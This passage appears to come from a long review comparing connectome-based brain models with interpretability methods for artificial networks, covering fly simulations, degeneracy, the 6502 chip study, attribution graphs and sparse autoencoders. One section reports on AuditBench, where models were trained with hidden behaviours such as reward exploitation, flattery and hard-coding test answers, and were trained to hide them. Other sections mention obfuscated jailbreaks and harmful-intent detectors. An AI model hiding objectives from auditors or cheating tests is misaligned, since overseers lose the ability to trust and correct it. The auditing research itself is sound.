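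These objections don't affect the main result, because one success with the wrong brain is enough to show that realistic walking is poor evidence for the right one. The missing control matters for the stronger claim that the worm's wiring contributed nothing. The third reviewer also asked how the team could have discovered that the model was wrong if they had not built it to be wrong. Brunton's team knew the brain was wrong because worms don't have legs, but someone who puts a slightly inaccurate fly brain into a fly's body would have no such obvious sign of the error.

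Hobbyists repeated the experiment less carefully in September 2026, after the release of the male fly's connectome. Their videos appeared to show a fly's brain playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game in which players slash blocks in time to music. Mineault looked at the demonstrations with available source code and found that most did not run the full loop from senses to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on one track and failed on others. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which placed a flexible trained network on top of the connectome or trained the whole system through it.

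### Whether a fly's own wiring helps

A team at Tsinghua University ran the comparison that the reviewer had asked Brunton's team for, though with a fly's connectome. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the FlyWire map as the wiring of a controller called FlyGM. They trained it to imitate an existing controller for a simulated fly, then improved it by reinforcement learning. They gave the same training to three alternatives:

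- a rewired version of the map, in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners
- a random network with the same total numbers of neurons and connections
- an ordinary artificial network with more parameters than FlyGM

The table gives the average error in the direction the fly faced, in degrees. At 7 radians per second, the fly is turning by about 400 degrees every second.

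| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning, 4 rad/s | Turning, 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring, with signs and synapse counts | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the first row, but the second is the fair comparison, because all connections in the rewired and random networks had equal strength. There, the real wiring's errors were still 19 to 37 percent smaller than the rewired network's. Turaga's suspicion was therefore only partly right. A random network could learn to walk roughly straight, but it failed completely at sharp turns, and the fly's wiring did better throughout.

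So the wiring contains something useful for controlling a fly's body, but FlyGM may not control the body as a fly does. FlyWire stops at the neck, so a trained decoder replaces the whole nerve cord. Each model neuron holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage and has its own trained properties. Jin and colleagues also treated glutamate as excitatory, the assumption that had spoiled the response to bitter taste in Shiu and colleagues' model. FlyGM still walks well, so good walking does not show whether the glutamate synapses have the right sign.

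A stricter control than the rewired network is also possible. Shuffling partners destroys the exact circuits, but it also destroys the similarity between the brain's two halves and the tendency of nearby neurons to connect. A network that kept these broad features but randomised the rest might do as well as the real one.

Jin and colleagues also used a random network to check their analysis of FlyGM's activity. Sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity in FlyGM but behaved much alike in the random network. This rules out the method of analysis as the source of the distinction. But in a random network the classes do not differ systematically in their connections, so the rewired network would have been a more demanding comparison.

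### Two chains with the same output

A chain of three units shows why behaviour doesn't determine a mechanism. The first weight multiplies the input to give the middle unit's value, and the second multiplies that value to give the output. If the weights are 2 and 3 in one chain and 6 and 1 in another, both chains output six times the input, but their middle units have different values for any nonzero input.

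| | First chain (2, 3) | Second chain (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 |
| Middle unit | 2 | 6 |
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Output after adding 1 to the middle unit | (2 + 1) × 3 = 9 | (6 + 1) × 1 = 7 |

Both chains multiply any input by 6, so no experiment that only varies the input and measures the output can tell them apart. Any other pair of weights whose product is 6, such as 12 and 0.5, would give the same results. Adding 1 to the middle unit does distinguish the chains, because the output rises by the second weight. Dividing 6 by that weight gives the first.

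Some perturbations do not distinguish the two chains. Switching the middle unit off gives an output of 0 in both, and doubling its value gives 12 in both. The experimenter also has to know how much the perturbation changed the unit's activity. Someone who stimulates a neuron with light without knowing this cannot tell a small change in activity passing through a strong connection from a large change passing through a weak one. In an artificial network, researchers can add exactly 1 to a unit's value.

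### Degeneracy in brains

Nervous systems have the same ambiguity, which is the degeneracy that Bargmann and Marder warned about. The standard reference is a 2004 paper by Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder, whose title gives its result: *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*.

Circuits that behave alike can differ greatly in how they work. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes 47 model networks of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that gives distinct responses to similar inputs. Four networks performed this task similarly well, with similar activity in their main cells, but had very different synaptic strengths. In one of the networks, a whole class of neurons, the mossy cells, never fired.

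Degeneracy also limits how well the results of perturbing one animal apply to another. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), neurons with very different internal properties can behave alike in isolation, yet respond unpredictably to the same change. An experimenter can use those responses to tell the neurons apart, but an intervention that works in one circuit may not work in another that looks the same.

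The number of circuits that count as equivalent depends partly on how closely they have to match. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports a search through a connectome-based model for the smallest set of neurons that could still do its task. The search found one smallest circuit when the permitted error was 0.05 and at least three when it was 0.10. Removing one interneuron from the best circuit ruined performance, but putting a different neuron in its place restored most of it. Researchers would normally take the first result as evidence that the circuit needs that cell.

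Some conclusions hold in spite of degeneracy. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, look for connections that must exist in every network that fits the data. Their simplest example is one neuron with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, whose response is

*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂)

Suppose the neuron responds with 1 when both inputs are 1, and with 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is −1. The first observation requires that *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1. The second requires only that *w*₁ − *w*₂ is zero or negative, because the neuron responds with 0 to any total that is zero or negative. The weights could be 0.5 and 0.5, 0 and 1, or −1 and 2, so the first connection may be excitatory, absent or inhibitory. But *w*₂ is at least 0.5 in every solution, so the second connection must exist and be excitatory. Researchers could check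 this prediction against a connectome.

Making a model perform harder tasks is a less reliable remedy. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as remembering a signal or keeping track of position, in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. More complex tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights more different. A virtual fly that could navigate, court and learn would therefore provide better evidence than one that only walks, but mainly about how activity unfolds in the brain rather than about individual synapses.

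### How many neurons to record

A connectome reduces the ambiguity because it fixes many of the numbers that would otherwise be free. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how many neurons researchers would have to record to determine the rest. They simulated a "teacher" network that stood in for a brain. They gave a "student" network the same connections, but not the properties of individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to its input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others.

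A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance. The minimum number depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, meaning how many independent patterns are needed to describe it, and not on the network's size. If the activity of 1,000 or 100,000 neurons is always a mixture of the same five patterns, five well-chosen neurons can reveal how much of each pattern is present. When the student was not given the connections, its predictions for unrecorded neurons failed.

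Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also applied this method to models of two real circuits, the fly's compass and a circuit that controls movement in fly larvae. Experimenters can use their theory to choose which neurons to record first. The theory also helps explain why Lappalainen and colleagues needed to know so little about T4 cells to pick out the realistic group among their 50 networks.

The result is good news for connectomics. A major limitation is that the teacher and student followed the same equations, so the student only had to find the right parameter values. If real neurons communicate by neuropeptides and the model's neurons don't, there may be no right values to find. Predicting activity well above chance also falls some way short of identifying how the circuit works.

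### Features in untrained networks

Interpretability researchers can see every weight and record every unit, so unlike Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student network, they don't have to infer a hidden mechanism. Their difficulty comes when they replace billions of numbers with a short explanation, because almost any other explanation might pass the same test.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a random-network control to sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made versions with random weights, which had learned nothing and could not predict text. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both kinds of model and scored the resulting features by a common automatic method. In this method, one language model reads passages that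 activate a feature and describes the feature. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained models. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced a trained model's inputs with fresh random numbers for each word, so the method could still produce low scores. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models than for the larger ones.

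Heap and colleagues think the structure may come from language itself. Most words are absent from any given sentence, so text is already a combination of a few active items from a long list. Write the input to a layer as *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is that list, mostly zeros, and each column of *D* is the direction for one item. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

A random network changes the directions that represent its inputs, but the same items stay active. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature for a particular word in a network that has never learned what the word means. In small simulations, random networks with nonlinear units sometimes made their inputs look even sparser.

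However, the features differed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as they should if the model combines words into more abstract ideas. In the random models, they stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't prove that a sparse autoencoder has found anything the model learned, but they also cite work in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. A later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, focuses on random baselines.

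### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test each one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to do this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

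A search of a network with six hidden units found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. For each circuit, there were on average 536 consistent ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every unit. That makes about 45,500 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible with one another.

Next they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might implement them. They tested each candidate with an interchange intervention, which involves running the network on one input, replacing the values of some units with the values those units had on a different input, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to parts of the network.

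Although this is a perturbation test, it did not settle the matter, and the two chains suggest one reason. Give each chain an input of 1, then replace the middle value with the one it would have had for an input of 2. The first chain's middle unit goes from 2 to 4 and the second's from 6 to 12, and both chains output 12. The swap does not separate the chains because it uses only values that each chain produces by itself, whereas adding 1 to the middle unit made their outputs differ.

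As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Selecting the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

XOR is an easy test because it has only four inputs, apart from some added noise. An explanation of a language model has to fit a vast range of text, which should rule out many alternatives. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why. They also allow that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them help people predict and control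 the network.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a follow-up, accepts their premise but makes that defence harder to rely on. It studies what happens when someone submits a circuit as evidence about a model, for example in a safety review, and concludes that such evidence does not hold up under changes to the analysis that any competent researcher could defend. Circuits obtained in different ways were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not versions of one explanation. The paper also cites a case in which two teams reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found both partly correct.

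### Controls that each field should demand

Anyone who presents a connectome model that behaves like an animal should retrain the system with shuffled wiring, and again with the sensors connected directly to the decoder. If a simulated fly walks equally well with the brain model bypassed, its walking is not evidence about the brain. Shiu and colleagues' feeding model passed a shuffling test of this kind. Modellers should also say which numbers they measured, which they fitted and which they chose by hand, as Eon did in its technical account but not in its announcement.

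Interpretability researchers should repeat their analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and report how much the scores differ. A score of 0.85 is weak evidence for an explanation if the random copy scores 0.83, but much stronger evidence if it scores 0.55. They should also vary choices such as which examples they use and how they remove a unit, and report every explanation that passes, not only the first.

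Random controls are not enough in either field. They rule out explanations that would fit almost anything, but they would not have ruled out Lappalainen and colleagues' networks with swapped cells, because those networks had the fly's real wiring and performed the task well. To choose between the remaining explanations, researchers need a perturbation that was not used to find them and for which the explanations give different predictions. For a brain model, someone has to make that perturbation in a living animal.

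## Testing the tools on a microprocessor and other known systems

Random-network controls can expose a method that finds structure almost anywhere. To learn whether a method finds the right structure, researchers have to try it on a system people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose a computer chip. "Unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level," Jonas told Science News in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*.

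Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran the Atari game console. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adding circuit is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors, which are electrical switches. Computer science students learn this hierarchy as undergraduates. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard analyses of neuroscience would recover it.

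### The wiring was enough for a running copy

Hobbyists and engineers had already mapped the chip. They dissolved its casing in hot sulphuric acid and took 72 photographs of the silicon through a light microscope. They then used software and their own judgement to trace 3,510 transistors and the wires between them, and inferred another 1,018 from the layout of the circuit.

Next they fed this map into a fairly generic simulator of transistor circuits. James, Silverman and Silverman report in *Visualizing a classic CPU in action* that the model was correct as soon as they finished tracing. The team also mapped the chip that connected the 6502 to a television, and the two simulated chips together ran real Atari games. According to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, the original map contained only eight errors.

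The 6502's complete wiring diagram was enough to build a running copy, because engineers know exactly what a transistor does, although people often cite the chip alongside the worm as a case in which such a diagram was not enough. One input-output rule covers every transistor on the main list, whereas Haspel and colleagues would have to measure a separate rule for each of the worm's neurons. The chip therefore supports the optimists' view that missing measurements can explain why nobody has a faithful copy of the worm. It supports the pessimists on a different point, because Jonas and Kording had a perfect copy of the chip and still could not explain how it worked with the usual tools.

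### Removing transistors

Jonas and Kording treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as behaviours. In their closest equivalent to damaging an animal's brain, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped only one for 186.

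No transistor is specialised for a game, though a neuroscientist who found such a pattern in an animal might conclude that some of the 186 were Donkey Kong cells. If only one of the three games adds two numbers while it starts up, breaking the adder will stop only that game, even though the adder would serve any program that needed a sum. The experiment correctly identifies which parts each game needs, but this is a poor guide to what those parts do.

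### Recording from transistors

In their other analyses, Jonas and Kording observed the chip's activity without interfering with it. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike, then looked for tuning, a relationship between a transistor's spike rate and the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with single-peaked curves, but none of the five they presented had any direct role in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because a game does different work and draws different things at different stages. A transistor that is busiest during a stage when the screen happens to be bright will look like a brightness detector.

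They next examined 64 transistors together. Most pairs had very weak correlations, which suggests that the transistors act independently, but a model based on independence was very poor at predicting how many would be active at once. This can happen because weak correlations add up. If 64 equally variable transistors have an average correlation of just 0.02, the variance of their total activity is 1 + 63 × 0.02 = 2.26 times what it would be if they were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairs and strong group effects in real neurons, and often hope to use it to learn how the neurons interact. Very simple interactions produce it in the chip, so we can learn little from the pattern about what either system is computing.

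Averaging activity over regions of the chip gave signals much like those from an electrode in brain tissue. Different regions had different rhythms, and power fell with frequency in roughly the way that some researchers take as a sign that a brain is near a critical point. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. The method correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it also indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder while the chip ran Donkey Kong, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Jonas and Kording could tell which results were correct only because they already knew how the chip works.

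Finally, they used all 3,510 transistors at once. A table *X* of every transistor's activity over time is too large to read, so they approximated it as

*X* ≈ *WH*

where *H* holds six patterns over time, *W* holds each transistor's share in each pattern, and no number is negative. They chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable result. When they compared the patterns with 25 signals that they knew the chip used, some matched the clock and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but knowing that a chip has a clock does not explain how it adds. To recognise them, Jonas and Kording also needed the list of 25, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

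An analysis of the wiring was somewhat more successful. In the part of the chip that contains three registers, an algorithm sorted the transistors into types by their connections. Some of these types matched real functions, such as holding a value between clock ticks. However, the map contains only one physical type of transistor, so the algorithm's types reflect where each transistor sits in the circuit. Jonas and Kording judged that they were still far from understanding the processor.

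### Is the chip a fair test?

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* argues that comparing the 6502 to brains and language models is misleading, because engineers designed the chip, while brains and language models develop gradually. Chip designers keep the levels of a computer separate so that the same hardware can run any program, so there is little reason for a transistor's activity to track anything in a game. Training, by contrast, adjusts a network's parts according to their effect on the final result, which ties its internal activity more closely to the outside world. As evidence, the essay cites human neurons that respond to Jennifer Aniston and the many interpretable units in artificial networks.

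Jonas and Kording anticipated part of this objection. They warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has few modules, one kind of transistor and no randomness. This only partly answers the essay, because a simple system can still have parts with no clear relation to its behaviour. The essay is probably right that a chip is an unusually hard case for studying tuning. But a unit that is easy to interpret may still be unimportant. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) cites studies in which the selectivity of single units poorly predicted their importance to a network's performance.

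The games are also poor behaviours to study. Nobody was playing them, because the simulator was too slow and the team had not reconstructed the hardware for the controls. Jonas and Kording concede that removing transistors would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat one arithmetic operation, but they point out that neuroscientists can rarely isolate a single computation. This defends the study as a criticism of neuroscience, but it applies less to interpretability, where researchers can isolate a task much more easily, as they did with the sentences about Mary and John.

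Engineers would also have used a different method. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes working out what each module does and then using the wiring to fit the modules into a hierarchy. Jonas and Kording agree that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. But nobody knows what a brain's modules are, or whether it has this kind of hierarchy.

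Another limitation, which matters more for interpretability, is that only one of these analyses, the removal of transistors, was an intervention. *neuroscience needs behavior* nevertheless presents the study as evidence that intervening on the processor could not explain it. Seol complains that interpretability tools only find correlations and so repeat the mistake made on the chip. That is fair for probes but not for activation patching, which swaps values between runs, as Méloux and colleagues' interchange interventions do.

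The equivalent on the chip would be to run it once on 2 + 3 and once on 4 + 3, then repeat 2 + 3 with one register's contents copied from the 4 + 3 run. If the answer changed from 5 to 7, that would be good evidence that the register held the first number. Jonas and Kording did not try anything like this, so their results are not evidence that it would have failed.

### Lindsay's proposal

Lindsay agrees that neuroscientists should test their tools, but would use artificial networks instead of chips, because the networks' units are more like neurons than transistors are and just as accessible to experimenters. A network only has to meet the assumptions of the method, as two different species of animal might, and doesn't have to work like a brain. This requirement rules out some tests, since most artificial networks have no natural noise or electrical rhythms to analyse.

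Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, and Lindsay counts this as an advantage. People who know the answer may find it in their results without noticing that the method did not lead them there. The six patterns on the chip, chosen by hand and compared with known signals, show how easily this could happen. Lindsay would instead judge a method by whether its findings lead to a successful experiment, on a scale of four grades:

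1. The results are empty or impossible to interpret.
2. They offer some intuition but do not suggest what to do next.
3. They suggest a specific experiment.
4. Someone does the experiment and it confirms the finding.

For example, a method might separate the activity of a digit-recognising network into patterns for the digit and patterns for noise in the image. If the separation is correct, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and report every result, including failures.

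This is a sensible standard, but incompatible explanations can correctly predict the same experimental result, as Méloux and colleagues found in their tiny networks. Tests with a known answer complement this standard because they can catch an explanation that predicts well but is wrong.

### Networks with a known circuit

Interpretability researchers have built systems with known workings on which to test their tools. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The paper compares earlier interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar shape. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Thurnherr and Riesen trained a network to recover the programs from the weights. It recovered more than 30 percent of them exactly, and more than 70 percent of the programs it produced did the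 same thing as the originals.

Compiled weights differ from trained weights, so a tool that works on compiled models may not work on trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore presents 85 small transformers trained to follow the compiled circuits. The training rewards each part of the circuit for playing the same role as its counterpart in the program, and penalises any contribution from outside the circuit.

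In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model to choose Mary over John using a known circuit, then ranked its connections by importance using various methods. Each method's score is the probability that a connection inside the true circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5. Random rankings scored 0.44. The best method, which uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, scored 0.81.

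Patching the connections one at a time scored only 0.28, even though this measures each effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and partly because testing connections one at a time can miss what happens when several change together. Removing transistors one at a time can miss such combined effects too. These scores come from a single small model, but they suggest that an exact measurement can still give the wrong circuit.

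After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its parts do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave this job to AI agents in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 of the InterpBench models. The agents received the correct circuit, proposed a role for each part and tested their proposals by intervening. The best agent picked the right one of five labels for 79 percent of the 163 parts, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common label. The best result for identifying the whole circuit's task was 83 percent. The agents' written descriptions of the parts were weaker, averaging at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually had reasonable ideas but often failed to test them properly.

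The usual test of a circuit also has problems. Researchers keep the circuit, replace the signals from the rest of the network, and measure how closely the output still matches the whole model's, which they call faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits, made by swapping parts of a known circuit for other parts, then checked how often each circuit gave the whole model's answer on new prompts.

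Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits in ten InterpBench models. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on new prompts in 0.7 to 16.3 percent of pairs, depending on the model. When the replacement signals were zeros, the range was 8.4 to 70.2 percent. Some altered circuits scored higher than the true one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to zeros, because the researchers always used signals from other prompts when they measured performance on new prompts.

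They attribute the errors to replacing the surrounding signals, which makes the remaining parts work under conditions that do not normally occur. In 100 selected cases where the worse circuit had received the better score, restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96. Forcing a transistor to stay on creates the same kind of artificial condition. The problem also affects circuits that automatic methods find in ordinary language models, where the error rate was between 13.2 and 24.4 percent.

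Even so, today's best tools do clearly better on these networks than the neuroscience methods did on the chip. They can often find the right parts and identify roughly what the parts are for. Much of the improvement probably comes from more informative interventions and from choosing a narrow task beforehand. The networks are also far easier to analyze. Khan and colleagues' circuits have two parts on average, though each part is much more complicated than a transistor. Unlike ordinary language models, their networks were trained in a way that confined the task to those parts.

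### Searching for a planted behaviour

In other tests, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask investigators to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 exercise, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They gave it 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They had also trained the models not to confess.

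The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses. When it could only chat with the model, it found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The addition that raised the rate most, to 58.0 percent, was a tool that does not examine the model's internals. It uses a second model to write varied openings, which the target model continues as plain text.

Tools that examine a model's internals helped mainly with the easier models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training. A tool meant to make models more honest cut the overall rate to 22.3 percent, partly because models admitted to faults they did not have.

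Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped substantially in one case, a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The agent's successes rose from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs after it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government. With other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

These scores measure whether an investigator can discover what a model does, which is easier than explaining how the model does it. They also depend on how well the investigator uses the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigating agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

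## What full access to artificial networks has yielded

Researchers who study an ordinary language model can't check their explanations against a known answer, because nobody built known mechanisms into the model. They do have every weight and every activation, so their progress tests the optimists' view that missing data held back the brain projects.

Researchers began with single units. Around 2020, Olah and others read circuits such as the car detector off the weights of image networks. This worked badly for language models because their units mix several features, which is called superposition, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) credits the underlying technique to neuroscientists, who devised it to analyse recordings from brains. A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at one point in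 a network but doesn't show how one feature leads to another.

### Tracing one answer through a model

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using sparse features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features influenced one another as the model produced a particular answer.

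In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One of their examples is the Dallas question that Amodei cited as a sign of progress. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The team took five steps to find out how.

1. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to replace Haiku's MLPs.
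2. They ran the sentence through the substitute network. Wherever its activations differed from Haiku's, they added the difference back as an "error node", and they copied Haiku's attention patterns. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as Haiku on this sentence.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed directly to every later one, which is its activation multiplied by the weight between them. A feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the later feature's input.
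4. They removed the features that had little influence on the answer. This typically makes a graph ten times smaller and loses about a fifth of the behaviour it explains. They then grouped similar features by hand and labelled each group according to the texts that activate it.
5. They changed the activations of these groups in Haiku itself and checked whether the effects matched the graph.

The evidence for the graph comes from the last step, not from the exact match in the second, which the corrections guarantee. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". When the team suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened, the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. When they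 replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a sentence about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

A model that had simply memorised the sentence about Dallas would not have done this. Haiku also seems to take a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

Using the same method, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Haiku plans rhymes in advance. They had expected it to improvise the second line of a couplet and find a rhyme only at the end. But when they gave it a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

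### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is a rough judgement rather than a measured rate. The cases they published come from that quarter, and even there they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Many of the failures involve attention. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". A model will correctly predict "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Earlier researchers had explained this in much smaller models. An attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, attends to the word that followed "Aunt" last time. The graph omits this step because the team copied the attention patterns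 from Haiku without explaining them.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues have since added attention to the graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). However, the result is not usually a simple circuit, because the model spreads the computation across many attention heads (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

Error nodes cause other failures. In one test, someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This failure matters because unusual inputs are often the ones safety researchers care about.

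The substitute network may also work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest transcoder for a smaller research model on a set of prompts that excluded easy ones. Without any corrections, it led to the same next word as the original on only 50 percent of them. When they made the same changes to features in a corrected substitute and in the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer.

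Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the graphs in a safety audit. They see a "very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the computation that mattered, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Sparse autoencoders in practical tasks

Attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders both depend on the idea that a sparse list of features captures what a model is doing. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such lists were useful in practice for detecting users who want help with something harmful. The result, which Hendrycks and Hiscott cite, was disappointing.

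The team trained its detectors on 4,046 requests, some of which contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). It tested the detectors on 3,850 requests from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

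A linear probe, which uses all the activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features fit them but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

The most informative test used a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder was working properly, because the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or had missed a concept that the model does represent. To decide, they would have needed a list of the model's true features, and they doubt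 that such a list exists.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at tasks where the autoencoders had seemed promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the same research, describes how an apparent advantage repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong enough method for comparison.

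Smith and colleagues refer readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Lee Sharkey and others, for more flaws in sparse autoencoders. *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper, cites the same review among works that explain why a single atlas of sparse features is not enough. One reason is that two autoencoders trained on the same model can produce different atlases.

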